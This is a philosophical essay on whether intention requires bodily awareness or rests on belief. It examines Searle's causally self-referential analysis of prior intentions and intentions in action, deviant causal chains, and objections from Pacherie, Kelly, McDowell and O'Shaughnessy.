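# Does intention require bodily awareness, or can it rest on belief? Searle's causal self-reference and its critics

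## What intention, belief and bodily awareness mean in this dispute

An intention is the state of someone who means to do something, such as raise an arm, write a book review or drive to Oxford. Philosophers of action ask what that state is and how it relates to what the person then does. Some hold that intending to do something is a kind of belief that one is doing it or will do it, or at least involves that belief. Others think an intention is a commitment, and that no belief could be one. The American philosopher John Searle held that a person typically experiences the intention she has while acting, as the experience of trying. Others have argued that nobody can act without being aware of their own body. These positions are easy to confuse because "intention", "non-cognitive" and "bodily awareness" each have more than one meaning.

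### Three forms of intention

Much of the modern discussion goes back to *Intention* (1957), by the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. *Intention* introduced the subject under three headings, which a single vote can illustrate. On Monday a committee member expresses an intention for the future when she says, "I'm going to vote for the motion on Friday." On Friday she raises her arm in order to vote for the motion, so voting for it is the intention with which she acts. She also raises her arm intentionally, which would not be true if a neighbour had yanked it up by the sleeve.

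An action can be intentional under one description and not under another. Anscombe's example is a man working a pump handle. He is moving his arm up and down, pumping water, filling a house's tank and, because the water is poisoned, poisoning the people who live there. Her test is whether a certain question "Why?" applies to what he is doing. It does not apply if he can truthfully answer, "I did not know I was doing that." Two men may make exactly the same movements, but only one who knows about the poison could be poisoning the household intentionally. Her account therefore ties intentional action to knowledge without assuming that intention is a kind of belief.

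According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), the main problem of the field is how the three forms of intention are related. Donald Davidson, whose papers shaped most later work, at first thought that the phrase "the intention with which" someone acts doesn't name a mental state. He took it to redescribe the action in terms of something the agent wants and a belief about how to get it. He gave up this view because of what he called pure intending. A person can intend to write a book review before she has opened the book, and then there is no action to redescribe. Most philosophers since have agreed with him that intention is a state of mind in its own right. A minority, drawing on Anscombe, reply that to intend something is already to be on the way to doing it, however little has happened so far.

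Searle distinguishes a prior intention, which a person forms before acting, from an intention in action, which she has while acting. She can have an intention in action without a prior intention. In *Minds Brains and Science*, Searle (1986) pointed out that people in ordinary conversation do not plan their next remark but still make it intentionally.

This distinction narrows the question about the body. The reviewer who has not opened the book is making no movement that she could feel, and the committee member intends to vote on Friday even while asleep on Thursday night. These cases refute the claim that every intention comes with a feeling of movement, so any version of "intention requires bodily awareness" worth discussing has to be about intention in action. Belief theories don't have this restriction, since a belief can be about what one will do as easily as about what one is doing.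 Their defenders count it as a merit that one idea covers all three forms of intention.

### Conditions of satisfaction and direction of fit

Suppose Ann wants to leave the room, believes that she will leave the room, and intends to leave the room. Searle uses a case like this to distinguish the content of a mental state from its type, which he calls its psychological mode. Ann's three states have the same content, that she will leave the room, but differ in mode. Each state also has conditions of satisfaction, meaning whatever must be the case for the belief to be true, the desire fulfilled or the intention carried out.

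Now suppose that Ann stays where she is. Her belief was false, and she should drop it, but the word "false" does not apply to her desire or her intention. *The Basic Structure of Intentionality, Action & Meaning*, a set of University of Western Ontario course notes on Searle, offers this as a test. A belief has to match the world, whereas the world has to come to match a desire or an intention, a difference philosophers call direction of fit. Kissine (2007) explains Searle's version of it in terms of what is responsible for a mismatch, which is the mind in the case of belief and the world in the case of desire and intention.

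Anscombe illustrated the same contrast with a man who goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows him, writing down whatever he puts in his basket. The two lists may end up identical. Thompson (1998) explains in *Intention*, an encyclopedia article on Anscombe's book, that if list and basket disagree, the detective puts things right by changing his list and the shopper by changing what is in the basket. The detective has made an error of judgement, whereas the shopper's error, in Anscombe's view, is one of performance.

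Direction of fit separates intention from belief but not from desire, which has the same direction of fit as intention. Intention and desire differ in what satisfies them. If Ann falls asleep and her friends carry her out, her desire to be out of the room is satisfied, but she has not carried out her intention to leave. Searle accounts for this by building causation into the intention's content, so that an intention is satisfied only if the intended action happens because of that very intention. Ann had the intention to leave even if she never got out of her chair, because this condition concerns only whether the intention succeeds.

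Anyone who thinks that intentions are beliefs needs to explain how a single state can guide action, like a shopper's list, and also be true or false, like a detective's list of what the shopper buys.

### Knowing what one is doing without watching

In Searle's example, a man walking to Hyde Park is also wearing out his shoes and moving in the general direction of Patagonia. If asked whether he is trying to get to the park or to get closer to Patagonia, he can answer at once without having to observe himself, even though his legs might move the same way for either purpose. Anscombe called this kind of knowledge non-observational. Philosophers call a person's non-observational knowledge of her own intentional actions practical knowledge.

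Anscombe's first example of knowledge without observation was bodily position. People usually know whether a leg is bent without looking or working it out from a tingle in the knee. Yin (2020), in *Anscombe on Sensations of Position*, identifies two requirements in Anscombe's definition of observation. There must be a sensation that one can describe separately from the thing known, and having that sensation must be one's criterion for saying what one says. On Yin's reading, knowledge of a bent leg normally meets neither requirement. Anscombe later said that wherever she had written of knowledge without observation, she should also have written of knowledge "without clues".

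Yin argues that it is a misreading to take Anscombe's "without observation" to mean "without sensation" and conclude that she had shown bodily feeling to be irrelevant. John McDowell, among others, denies that Anscombe's "sensations of position" have any felt quality. The passages Yin quotes do not seem to me to contain that denial: Anscombe allows that a person may know her leg is bent *because* she has sensations, and denies only that she knows it *by* identifying them. If that is right, a sensation can cause knowledge without serving as evidence for it, and practical knowledge is compatible with either answer to the question of whether intention requires bodily awareness.

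Searle and Anscombe also disagree about what the walker knows. For Searle, the walker knows his own state of mind, meaning what he is trying to do. Anscombe held that an agent can also know without observation what is actually happening, so long as the agent is the one doing it. She resisted dividing action into an intention known from within and an event that only observation could reveal.

Belief theorists take this to support their view. If someone who acts intentionally knows what she is doing, and knowing involves believing, then she also has a belief about what she is doing. The argument has two weak points. *Practical Knowledge*, a chapter on the later part of Anscombe's book, argues that knowing what one is doing is not strictly required for doing it intentionally. *How We Know What We're Doing* accepts that people have this knowledge but argues that they infer it from their intentions,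 which are not beliefs.

### Two senses of "non-cognitive"

Calling intention non-cognitive can mean that it is not a belief. Michael Bratman's planning theory is non-cognitive in this sense. He takes an intention to be a practical commitment that controls conduct, resists reconsideration, and provides a starting point for reasoning about means. Someone who has decided to fly to Paris, for example, stops weighing whether to go and starts looking for a ticket. Neither the commitment nor its effects need involve any feeling.

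The other sense is that intention is felt, meaning that it is or includes an experience. Searle's account of intention in action is non-cognitive in both senses, which may be why people confuse them. But the two are easy to separate. Someone can keep the plan to fly to Paris through a week of hardly thinking about it. And a belief theorist could grant that acting usually comes with an experience of trying, but deny that the experience is part of the intention.

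So even a successful argument that intention is not belief would not by itself show that intention is an experience, let alone a bodily one. Bratman's view is also compatible with intention not being belief.

### Three senses of "bodily awareness"

The most obvious candidate for bodily awareness is sensation from the limbs. Proprioception, the sense of where one's body parts are and how they are moving, depends on receptors that register muscle stretch, tendon tension and joint position. (The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bodily Awareness* notes a narrower use, in which the term covers only position and "kinaesthesis" covers movement.) People notice surprisingly little bodily sensation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bodily Awareness* (2011) describes a study in which Eric Schwitzgebel had participants wear a device that beeped at random intervals and asked whether they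 had been feeling anything in the left foot just before the beep. Answers varied widely, and one participant reported a sensation only 16% of the time. The study covered only touch in one foot, but it is a reason to be cautious about claiming that people constantly feel the limbs they are using.

The experience of trying to move is distinct from bodily sensation. Searle says that a person pushing a car that will not budge still has the experience of trying to move it. She also feels her muscles tighten and the metal press against her hands, so she has both kinds of awareness at once. Searle uses two other cases to separate them. When the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield electrically stimulated patients' motor cortex, their limbs moved, and the surprised patients told him that he had done it and they had not. Presumably they could feel the limb move, but they had no experience of moving it. In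 a case from William James, a patient with an anaesthetised arm is told to raise it in a dark room while someone holds it at his side. He tries, believes he has raised it, and is astonished to learn that it never went up. Searle concludes that this man did have the intention to raise his arm.

Unconscious motor control also uses information about the body. Reaching for a cup requires detailed information about the arm's length and current position, and the nervous system can use that information without the person being aware of any of it. This is awareness at most in a loose sense, but some arguments that action depends on the body establish only this kind of dependence.

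"Intention requires bodily awareness" can therefore mean three different things. If bodily awareness is sensation from the limbs, James's patient looks like a counterexample. If it is the experience of trying, he is not one, because he did experience trying. If it is motor control, the claim is plausible for skilled movement, but it is not about what anyone feels and is compatible with a belief theory.

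Another mistake is to treat a claim about acting as a claim about intending. Brian O'Shaughnessy, the philosopher most associated with the idea that action needs bodily awareness, held in 1980 that in order to act we must be conscious, below the level of attention, of every point of the body. He later found this implausible. According to an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he came to think that people are ordinarily aware of the body as an undifferentiated whole, and that acting brings a precise awareness of the parts in use. Both claims are about action, and a person can intend to do something she is unable to do. For example, a woman who has become paralysed overnight and does not know it yet can still intend to get out of bed.

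Searle's own account, however, suggests how bodily awareness could matter to intention as well as to action. He held that intentions work only against a background of skills and abilities. To form the intention to drive to Oxford, he says, one must be able to drive. If nobody could acquire such skills without ever having felt their body, then intention would depend on bodily awareness indirectly, through learning. Even so, a person who had learned the skills would not need bodily feeling as a part of each later intention.

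### What could show that something is necessary

The claim that intention requires bodily awareness means that there cannot be an intention without it, and the same goes for belief. One genuine counterexample refutes such a claim, but no number of supporting cases can prove it. For example, every human being who has ever intended anything had a heartbeat at the time, but nobody thinks a heartbeat is part of intending.

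Argument is the only method here that could establish a necessity outright, by deriving it from what intention is. But its premises usually need support, which tends to come from judgements about cases. Those judgements show how people apply the word "intend", which matters if the question is about the ordinary concept. They are weaker evidence of that usage when they conflict or change with the wording of the case.

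Reports on patients can show what is possible because they describe what actually happened. Yin quotes a doctor's report, printed by James, on a boy with almost no feeling in his body. With his eyes shut, the boy raised his arm when asked and kept it up without trouble. After a minute or two the arm began to sink without his noticing, and he kept saying that he could hold it there. This is strong evidence that a person can raise an arm on purpose without feeling it. But the case is a genuine counterexample only if bodily feeling was completely absent, and violent overextension of the boy's joints did produce a dull feeling of strain. Nothing in the report suggests that he lacked the experience of trying.

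Unlike a case history, an experiment lets a researcher change one factor while holding others steady. If people's sense of control over a movement rises and falls while their intention stays the same, the two are at least partly separate. This doesn't show that intention can survive without any sense of control, unless the experiment removed that sense entirely. If the two always changed together, the sense of control could be part of the intention, an effect of it, or an effect of something that also causes the intention.

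## Searle's analysis of intention as causally self-referential

Searle first published his account in the 1979 article "The Intentionality of Intention and Action" and expanded it in chapters 3 and 4 of his book *Intentionality* (1983). *Minds Brains and Science* contains a simpler version. His central claim is that when a person intends to raise her arm, part of what she intends is that the arm should go up because of that very intention. He called this feature causal self-reference.

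Searle called this kind of causation intentional causation, meaning that either the cause represents the effect or the effect represents the cause. When someone goes to the movies because she wants to, her desire represents the action it causes. Intentional causation can also run from the world to the mind. In an example from *The Basic Structure of Intentionality, Action & Meaning*, a person sees that the cat is on the mat, and the cat's being there causes the visual experience that represents it. A collision between billiard balls doesn't qualify, because the motion of the first ball is not about the motion of the second. Searle understood causation here in the everyday sense of one thing making another happen, rather than as a matter of scientific laws or regular patterns of one event following another.

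### Raising an arm

Suppose a committee member decides, during a long speech, to raise her arm when the chair calls the vote. She now has a prior intention. Ten minutes later the chair calls the vote and she raises her arm, and while she is raising it she has an intention in action. Searle wrote out the content of both states. Slightly reworded, his formulas are:

- Prior intention: *this prior intention causes an intention in action, which causes my arm to go up.*
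- Intention in action: *this intention in action causes my arm to go up.*

The self-reference is in the word "this", which picks out the very state whose content the formula gives.

If all goes well, the prior intention causes the intention in action, which causes the arm to go up. Her action of raising her arm consists of the intention in action and the arm movement it causes. Her prior intention is a cause of the action but not part of it. Ludwig Wittgenstein famously asked what remains of a person's raising her arm once you take away the arm's going up, and on Searle's analysis the answer is the intention in action.

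On this two-part picture, the committee member's trying to raise her arm and the arm's going up are equally parts of what she did. In the lectures, Searle contrasted this with two older views. Behaviourists tried to define actions as bodily movements only. Other philosophers held that people only ever really perform inner acts of will, and that if the arm then goes up, that is just good luck.

The two formulas also differ in that a prior intention represents the whole action, whereas an intention in action represents only the movement. The intention in action is itself one half of the action, so it only has to bring about the other half, the movement. *Collective Intentions and Collective Intentionality* contrasts intentions with beliefs and desires by saying that actions satisfy intentions, while states of affairs satisfy beliefs and desires. That is right for prior intentions, but too simple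 for intentions in action as Searle describes them.

Actions without a prior intention begin at the second step, as when a driver on her way to the office changes gear without separately deciding to. Proust (2012), in *Action*, counts Searle's treatment of such cases among his theory's main innovations, because on his account unplanned actions share part of the structure of planned ones.

Searle used the formulas to spell out what has to happen for an intention to succeed. When a toddler reaches for a biscuit, her intention to reach has to move her hand. The formulas may seem to also require her to have thoughts about her own intention, which would be absurd. But she doesn't need even the concept of an intention, just as she doesn't need the concept of a visual experience to see the biscuit. Philosophers dispute whether even this weaker claim puts too much into the content of an intention.

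### What it takes to fulfil a desire

Ann's friends carried her out of the room while she was asleep, so she got what she wanted but did not do what she intended. Searle said that desires normally cause the things people want, as in the trip to the movies, but a desire can be fulfilled without causing what the person wants.

People can want to perform actions, so the difference isn't just that Ann wanted a state of affairs and intended an action. Suppose that on Monday the committee member wants to vote for the motion, but by Friday she has forgotten about it. On Friday a colleague gives her a new reason to support the motion, and she votes for it. Monday's desire is fulfilled, because she has done what she wanted to do. Now suppose instead that on Monday she *intended* to vote for it, then forgot. She still votes for it intentionally on Friday, but she is not carrying out Monday's intention,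 because it played no part in what she did.

This pair of cases is good evidence for Searle's analysis. In both, she performs the same action intentionally, and only a causal link from Monday's state to Friday's vote is missing. Its absence matters for the intention but not for the desire.

### Deviant causal chains

Causation by itself is not enough to make an action intentional, however. In 1966 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a nephew who wants to kill his uncle to inherit a fortune. The thought agitates him so much that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who happens to be the uncle. The nephew's desire caused the death he wanted, but he did not kill his uncle intentionally. Philosophers call the route from the nephew's desire to the death a deviant causal chain.

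Davidson described a case in which the deviation happens inside the agent's own body. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. He wanted this to happen and his wanting it made it happen, but he did not let go intentionally. Davidson held that reasons cause actions, and that the result is intentional only if they cause it in the right way. He despaired of spelling out what the right way was.

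Searle used his two formulas to do part of that job. Suppose the nephew not only wants to kill his uncle but has formed a prior intention to do so. Under the formula, that prior intention is satisfied only if it causes an intention in action of killing the uncle, which then causes the movements that kill him. The nephew had no such intention in action. He was steering, and perhaps braking, when the agitation took over. The climber likewise never had an intention in action of letting go, even if he had already decided to let go at the count of ten and the decision unnerved him at the count of three.

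This result depends on the intermediate step that Searle builds into the content of the intention, not on self-reference alone. If the nephew's intention had the simpler content *this intention causes my uncle's death*, the accident would have satisfied it, since the intention did cause the death. Pacherie (2000), in *The Content of Intentions*, credits the distinction between prior intentions and intentions in action with helping to solve several difficulties, and these two cases illustrate how it can help.

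Another well-known case, which Davidson credited to Daniel Bennett, does include an intention in action. A man shoots at someone, intending to kill him, and misses badly. The noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. The gunman pulls the trigger on purpose, in order to kill the victim, and this causes the victim's death.

To deal with this, Searle pointed out that intentions in action can be complex. His example is Gavrilo Princip, who assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914. Princip intended to move his finger, thereby fire the gun, thereby shoot the Archduke, and thereby strike a blow against Austria. He also displaced many air molecules, but he did not intend to. If an intention's content includes the steps by which the agent means to get the result, then the gunman's intention required that the victim die from a bullet. His intention was only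 partly satisfied, because he fired the gun but did not kill the man in the way he intended.

It is unclear, though, how much of the route the content includes. If the bullet had bounced off a wall and hit the victim in the neck, most people would say that the gunman killed him intentionally, even though he hadn't planned the ricochet. They might hesitate if it had bounced off nine walls.

### Continuous control and planned regularity

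Davidson's climber can be changed so that Searle's formulas no longer exclude him. Suppose the climber begins to let go, so that he has an intention in action of loosening his grip. The moment he starts, he is so horrified at what he is doing that his hand goes numb and the rope slips out. His intention in action caused his grip to loosen, so the formula *this intention in action causes my grip to loosen* is satisfied, taken literally. But it seems wrong to say that he let go intentionally, because his hand failed him when he was only about to let go.

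In chapter 4 of *Intentionality*, Searle added two conditions to deal with chains of this sort. The first, the continuous efficacy of the intention's content, requires an intention in action to keep causing the movement, as the agent represents it, for as long as the movement lasts. When someone deliberately lets out a rope, what she is trying to do continuously affects how fast her fingers open, and she could stop halfway if she changed her mind. In the altered case, the climber's intention set off a nervous reaction and then had no further effect. Had he intended to open his hand slowly, or to let go with only two fingers, the rope would have slipped just the same.

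The second condition is a reasonable degree of planned regularity. The intention must bring about its result in a way that the agent could count on when planning what to do. An unusual mechanism can meet this condition. If surgeons replace a patient's damaged nerve with an implant that carries signals by radio, and her arm then goes up whenever she tries to raise it, she raises it intentionally. Suppose instead that a patient has a severed nerve and no implant, and that the strain of trying to raise her arm happens to trigger a muscle spasm that lifts it. Nobody could plan on that, and she does not seem to have raised her arm intentionally.

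These conditions are plausible but vague, and two difficulties remain. Searle considered a man whose arm is rigged up, without his knowledge, so that someone else makes it go up whenever he tries to raise it. Searle judged that the action belongs to the other person. But the arrangement could be perfectly reliable, and the control would also be continuous if the other person copied every change in what the man was trying to do. So the verdict seems to need a further rule against another agent's intention coming in between, and the formula *this intention in action causes my arm to go up* doesn't mention other people.

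The other difficulty is that a philosopher who rejects causal self-reference can also adopt continuous control and planned regularity as conditions on intentional action. The harder deviant chains are therefore weak support for Searle's formulas in particular. The case of the forgetful committee member supports them better, because it depends on whether one particular intention had any effect.

People's judgements are also vague, as the examples of the bullet and the walls suggest, so the vagueness is less of a problem than it seems. An account that gave a sharp answer about the ninth wall would be more precise than the ordinary concept it describes.

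### An intention that fails is still an intention

Searle held that an intention is satisfied only if it causes what it represents. An intention that causes nothing is unsuccessful, but it is still an intention, just as a false belief is still a belief.

On Searle's account, a person can have an intention in action even if it fails to cause the intended movement. A hospital patient, for example, might wake in the dark, not knowing that a strap is holding her left arm to the bed. A nurse asks her to raise the arm. She tries, but it stays where it is. On Searle's account she has an intention whose content is that this very intention cause her arm to go up, and it fails because it does not cause that. If causing the movement were necessary for having the intention, she would have had no intention for the strap to frustrate. It would also be hard to explain why her shoulder tensed or why she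 was surprised. Searle took the same view of James's patient with the anaesthetised arm.

The misreading is even more obviously wrong for prior intentions. As McDowell (2011) points out, no action will follow a prior intention if the person changes her mind, forgets, or is prevented from acting. If the causal requirement were a condition on an intention's existence, whether the committee member had an intention on Monday would depend on whether she remembered it on Friday.

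Searle's account implies that only a creature with a working arm can *carry out* an intention to raise it. Someone might argue that only such a creature can even have the intention, because an intention to raise an arm has to make the arm move, but that premise misreads Searle's account.

### The experience of acting

Searle modelled his account of action on perception. Kelly, in *Closing the Gap*, uses a truck to explain the perceptual half. If you are really seeing a truck in front of you, the truck must be causing your visual experience. If a drug made you hallucinate a truck exactly where one happened to be parked, your experience would be correct about the layout of the street, but you would not be seeing the truck. So for Searle the content of a visual experience is roughly *there is a truck there, and its being there causes this visual experience*.

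In normal cases, the committee member has an experience of raising her arm, which Searle called the experience of acting. This experience causes the movement, whereas in perception the object causes the experience. A failed attempt corresponds to a hallucination, since the hospital patient with the strapped arm had an experience of acting without any movement, just as someone who hallucinates has an experience of seeing without any object. In Penfield's patients, the movement occurred without the experience of acting.

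Searle said that both kinds of experience present their objects, whereas beliefs and prior intentions only represent them. A person in a windowless room can believe that there is a truck outside, but when she sees a truck, she has it directly before her. Similarly, the committee member can have a prior intention on Monday, but she has the experience of acting only while she is acting or trying to act.

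He extended the comparison to memory, and Proust regards this shared structure as one of the attractions of the theory. To remember a birthday party, as opposed to knowing about it from photographs, a person's memory has to come from the party itself. The resulting scheme looks like this:

| State | Direction of fit | Causal link required for satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Mind must match world | None |
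| Memory of an event | Mind must match world | The event causes the memory |
| Visual experience | Mind must match world | The object causes the experience |
| Desire | World must match mind | None |
| Prior intention | World must match mind | The prior intention causes the action |
| Intention in action | World must match mind | The intention in action causes the movement |

Searle's scheme also distinguishes the experience of acting from the feeling of the arm moving. Feeling an arm rise is a kind of perception, so the arm's position has to cause the feeling. The experience of acting, by contrast, is supposed to cause the arm's rising. The two are easy to confuse because they nearly always occur together, as they do for the person pushing the car that will not budge.

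### Whether an intention in action can be unconscious

The lectures could easily give the impression that the intention in action is just the experience of acting. Searle began there with conscious experiences of effort, called them the mental component of the action, and then said that the mental component is an intention. Cunning (1999), in *Agency and Consciousness*, reads him along these lines, as holding that every action includes the agent's consciousness of what she is doing, and objects that people sometimes act without this awareness.

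In chapter 3 of *Intentionality*, though, Searle said that a person can act intentionally without being conscious of what she is doing, and that the intention in action then exists without any experience of acting. He added that the experience may have felt qualities, but that these are not essential to the intention. He compared this to blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual part of the brain can give correct answers about objects that they insist they cannot see. Their visual system supplies the information without the usual visual experience. Similarly, a driver deep in conversation may change gear with the usual purpose but without the usual experience of acting.

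This fits Searle's general view that a mental state can be about something without being conscious, which *Intentionality* (1984), a review of the book in the *Review of Metaphysics*, reports. In the lectures he also accepted Freud's claim that the mental states behind people's behaviour are often unconscious. So Cunning's examples of unaware action weaken the 1983 account less than they would if every intention in action had to be conscious.

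Searle kept some link between intention and consciousness. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he argued that an unconscious state counts as mental only if it is the sort of state that could become conscious. This limits what kinds of creature can have intentions, but it does not require each intention to come with an experience.

Searle thought that intention in action is typically felt, but he did not claim that it necessarily is. The difference matters because people often cite him as the philosopher for whom intention is something felt. Anyone who wants to defend the stronger thesis has to find another argument.

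### The belief that goes with an intention

Searle did think that intending involves belief. In chapter 1 of *Intentionality* he tried to see how many mental states could be analysed as combinations of belief and desire. Fear, for instance, looks like believing that something bad may happen while wanting it not to. When he reached intention he called it "perhaps the hardest case of all", a remark that *Collective Intentions and Collective Intentionality* quotes with approval. The best he could offer was a partial result, which in plain notation is:

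Intend (I do A) → Believe (it is possible that I do A) and Desire (I do A)

Anyone who intends to do A believes that she can and, in some sense, wants to. But a person can believe that she could eat a third slice of cake, and want to eat it, without intending to. According to Searle, belief and desire leave out the special way in which intentions cause behaviour, which causal self-reference was meant to capture.

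The belief that the formula requires is only that doing A is possible. This is weaker than believing that one will do A, and much weaker than the knowledge of what one is doing that Anscombe had in mind. The hospital patient meets the condition because she thinks she can raise her arm. A golfer lining up a very long putt also meets it, even if she expects to miss.

In the lectures, Searle held that each intention depends on further beliefs, which he called the network. A man who intends to drive from London to Oxford must believe that he has a car and that Oxford is within driving distance. Without beliefs like these, there would be no fact about what he intended to do. But Searle also held that desire motivates most action, and that we use beliefs only to work out how best to satisfy it.

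Calling Searle's view "non-cognitive" can be misleading, because he accepted that intention entails a belief, as do those who hold the weak version of the belief theory. They disagree about which belief it entails. The weak belief theorist requires the agent to believe that she is doing the thing or will do it, and the golfer has no such belief. Searle also denied that any number of beliefs and desires together produce an intention.

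### Mental acts and holding still

In the lectures Searle wrote that actions "characteristically" consist of a mental component and a physical one. He qualified the claim because some actions involve no bodily movement. In *Intentionality* he discussed several kinds of such action and argued that his account covers them without any change in its structure.

Suppose someone asks you to form a mental image of the Eiffel Tower, and you do. For Searle, your intention in action has the content *this intention in action causes me to have a mental image of the Eiffel Tower*. The analysis is the same as for raising your arm, except that the intention causes a mental event instead of the arm's going up.

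The distinctions between doing something, trying and failing to do it, and having it happen to you all apply to thinking, which is good evidence that mental acts are actions in the same sense as raising an arm. Sometimes an image of the Eiffel Tower just pops into your head, much as a limb moves when a surgeon stimulates the brain. At other times you try to picture an old schoolteacher's face and nothing comes, as in the case of the strapped arm. Deviant causal chains occur in thinking too. For example, you might try so hard to remember a name that you give up in annoyance and go for a walk, then be reminded of it by a shop sign.

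If someone tells you to hold still and you comply, then in Searle's view the content of your intention is that this intention cause there to be no movement. He treated refraining the same way. When a guest who has been told not to insult Smith holds back a remark, her intention has to bring about the absence of the insult. These cases show that an intention concerning the body need not be an intention to move it, but they depart less from the bodily model than the Eiffel Tower case does. A person who holds still for a portrait constantly uses her muscles to keep her posture, and may be more aware of her body than usual.

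The mental acts are therefore the real test of whether intention needs the body. A defender of the bodily requirement could reply that these acts involve the body more than they seem to. William James reported that when he looked closely at his own efforts of thinking, he found mostly movements in his head and throat. But even if people always tensed their brows when trying to remember a name, the tensing would only accompany the trying, as a heartbeat does. They aren't trying to tense their brows, and they would succeed just as well if they remembered the name with a relaxed face.

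On Searle's account, an intention to raise an arm succeeds only if the arm goes up, because the arm's going up is part of the intention's content. Having the intention requires no movement, as the strapped arm shows, and no sensation from the arm. It doesn't even require a conscious experience of trying on each occasion, although there usually is one. An intention to picture the Eiffel Tower can succeed whatever the limbs do. Searle did insist that the brain realises all these states and that a person needs certain skills to form certain intentions, as a driver does, but neither having a brain nor having a skill is a way of being aware of a body.

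A defender of bodily awareness might still appeal to how the committee member picks out her own arm. Searle's formula contains the words "my arm" without explaining how she does this, and she does not do it by looking at several arms and choosing one. If she can intend to move that arm directly because she feels it from the inside, or once did, then the content of such intentions would depend on bodily awareness, though only for actions that use the body. Searle's formulas are compatible with this suggestion but do not support it.

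## Objections to Searle's analysis and rival accounts of intention in action

On Searle's analysis, a toddler reaching for a biscuit needs no concept of an intention, but the content of her intention still refers to that intention. Pacherie reports that David Armstrong, Tyler Burge and McDowell objected to this self-reference in 1991. They agreed with Searle that an intention succeeds only if it brings about what the person intends, but denied that the toddler herself represents this requirement.

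### Where the causal condition belongs

The case of the forgetful committee member does not settle this dispute. It shows that Monday's intention had to cause Friday's vote to succeed, whereas Monday's desire did not. Searle attributes this difference to the intention's content. But a critic can say that the content is simply *I vote for the motion*, and that an intention, by its nature, succeeds only if it causes the action. Similarly, a signature is genuine only if the right person wrote it, even though it spells out only a name.

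Kelly proposes a solution of this kind for perception. He argues that a person sees the truck only if it causes the visual experience, but that this causal condition is not part of how the street looks to the person. He also finds a conflict in Searle's work. Searle held that the content of any mental state must be accessible to consciousness in principle, but also that a description of conscious experience would not reveal the causal condition. If the condition is inaccessible to consciousness even in principle, then by Searle's own rule it is not part of the content.

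Searle (2005), in *The Phenomenological Illusion*, grants that people don't typically experience their intentions as causing their actions. He thinks they can become aware of the causal condition indirectly, by comparing an ordinary movement with one that a surgeon produces by stimulating the brain. Searle had put a similar comparison about perception to Kelly. Someone with an extraordinary visual imagination pictures a yellow Volkswagen exactly as it would look if she saw it, and the only difference is that she feels she is producing the image herself. Kelly replies that even if this shows that seeing feels like something she is not causing, it doesn't show that seeing feels like something the car is causing.

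The comparison works better for action. A person who raises her arm and then has a surgeon make it rise can notice that she was making it happen the first time. But Searle's formula needs the content "this intention is making my arm go up", and what she notices is only "I am making my arm go up".

In 1991, Searle replied to his critics mainly by distinguishing what an intention represents from how it represents it. His formula for causal self-reference is a theorist's description of the intention's content, and a toddler can have the intention without having that description in mind. Similarly, a photograph shows a street from a particular spot without showing the camera. Pacherie accepts the distinction but thinks Searle still has to explain how an intention can show the causal relation without describing it.

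Pacherie tries to explain intentions in action using the neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod's work on motor representations, which prepare and steer movements. When someone reaches for a glass of water, the motor representation includes estimates of the path the arm should take, the shape the hand should have and the force needed to lift the glass. Feedback fills in the details during the movement. The representation presents the glass as something to grasp, say with thumb and forefinger, rather than as an object of a certain shape. Pacherie concludes that an intention in action represents a process leading to a result, and that an infant or an animal could have one without any concepts.

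Pacherie tests this on two cases. In the first, which she adapts from Searle, electrodes on a man's scalp detect his intention to raise his arm, and they switch on a magnet in the ceiling. The magnet pulls up his metal watch, and his arm with it. His intention caused his arm to go up, so the case literally satisfies Searle's formula, but he doesn't seem to have carried out his intention. Pacherie argues that this is because the intention represented his arm going up in a particular way, and it went up in a different way.

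Pacherie's second case shows that the content must refer to the intention itself, even though her first might suggest that specifying the right process is enough. At ten o'clock a speaker is about to drink from the glass in front of her when a loud noise startles her, and she forgets her intention. Five minutes later she forms a new intention to drink, and drinks. Both intentions represented exactly the same process, but she acted only on the second. Pacherie suggests that this is because of the perceptual part of each intention. The first intention included a perception of the glass at ten o'clock and represented that particular perception as part of the process of reaching and drinking, but that process never took place. She concludes that Searle was half right, because intentions in action do refer to themselves, but only as a result of other features of their content.

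This probably doesn't reduce self-reference to anything simpler, because requiring that this particular perception lead to the reaching is already a requirement about what one particular mental state causes. Pacherie seems to have moved the self-reference from the intention to the perception. Kelly's approach, extended to intention, handles the glass example more easily. On this approach, the ten o'clock intention failed because it didn't cause any drinking, and its content can be as simple as the toddler's.

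If Kelly's approach is right, the causal condition gives no reason to think that the body is part of intention. Pacherie does make the body part of the content of an intention in action, because motor representations represent the body as exerting force and use information about where the limbs are. But Jeannerod thought that people are normally unconscious of these representations, and become conscious of them when something blocks or delays the movement. So on Pacherie's account, an intention to move can represent the body without the person being aware of it at all. The account also doesn't obviously extend to picturing the Eiffel Tower, which doesn't require a grip or a trajectory.

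### Crossing a street

O'Shaughnessy and McDowell object to a different part of Searle's formula, the words "my arm to go up". McDowell (2011), in *Some Remarks on Intention in Action*, describes a woman on a kerb who intends to cross the street when the light turns green. On Searle's analysis, seeing the green light makes her prior intention start to produce intentions in action, but these are about the movements of her legs rather than about crossing the street.

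O'Shaughnessy pointed out that Searle's analysis leaves out the intention to finish an action already under way. His own example was a swimmer crossing the Channel from Dover to Calais. Similarly, a woman halfway across a street still intends to get to the other side. This intention is about something she has yet to do, so it isn't one of Searle's intentions in action, which are about what her legs are doing now.

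Searle replied that a pedestrian's prior intention to cross the road doesn't disappear when she steps off the kerb. As she walks, it shrinks to cover only the rest of the crossing, and it keeps producing the intentions in action that move her legs.

McDowell finds this needlessly complicated. Suppose the woman crosses on the spur of the moment because she has seen a friend. Halfway over, she too intends to get to the other side, so Searle has to give her a shrinking intention about the future as well, even though she had no prior intention that it could be left over from. McDowell thinks one intention is enough in both cases. The woman who waited for the light had an intention for the future, and that same intention became an intention in action when she saw that the time had come and began to walk. It was about crossing the street all along, and as she walks, more of the crossing is behind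 her and less is ahead.

This requires her to keep track of time and of her progress. McDowell compares it to retaining knowledge. Someone who knows that the light is turning green will later express the same knowledge by saying that it turned green a while ago. Other projects need more complicated tracking. For example, a baker who has beaten the eggs must know that she still has to fold in the flour.

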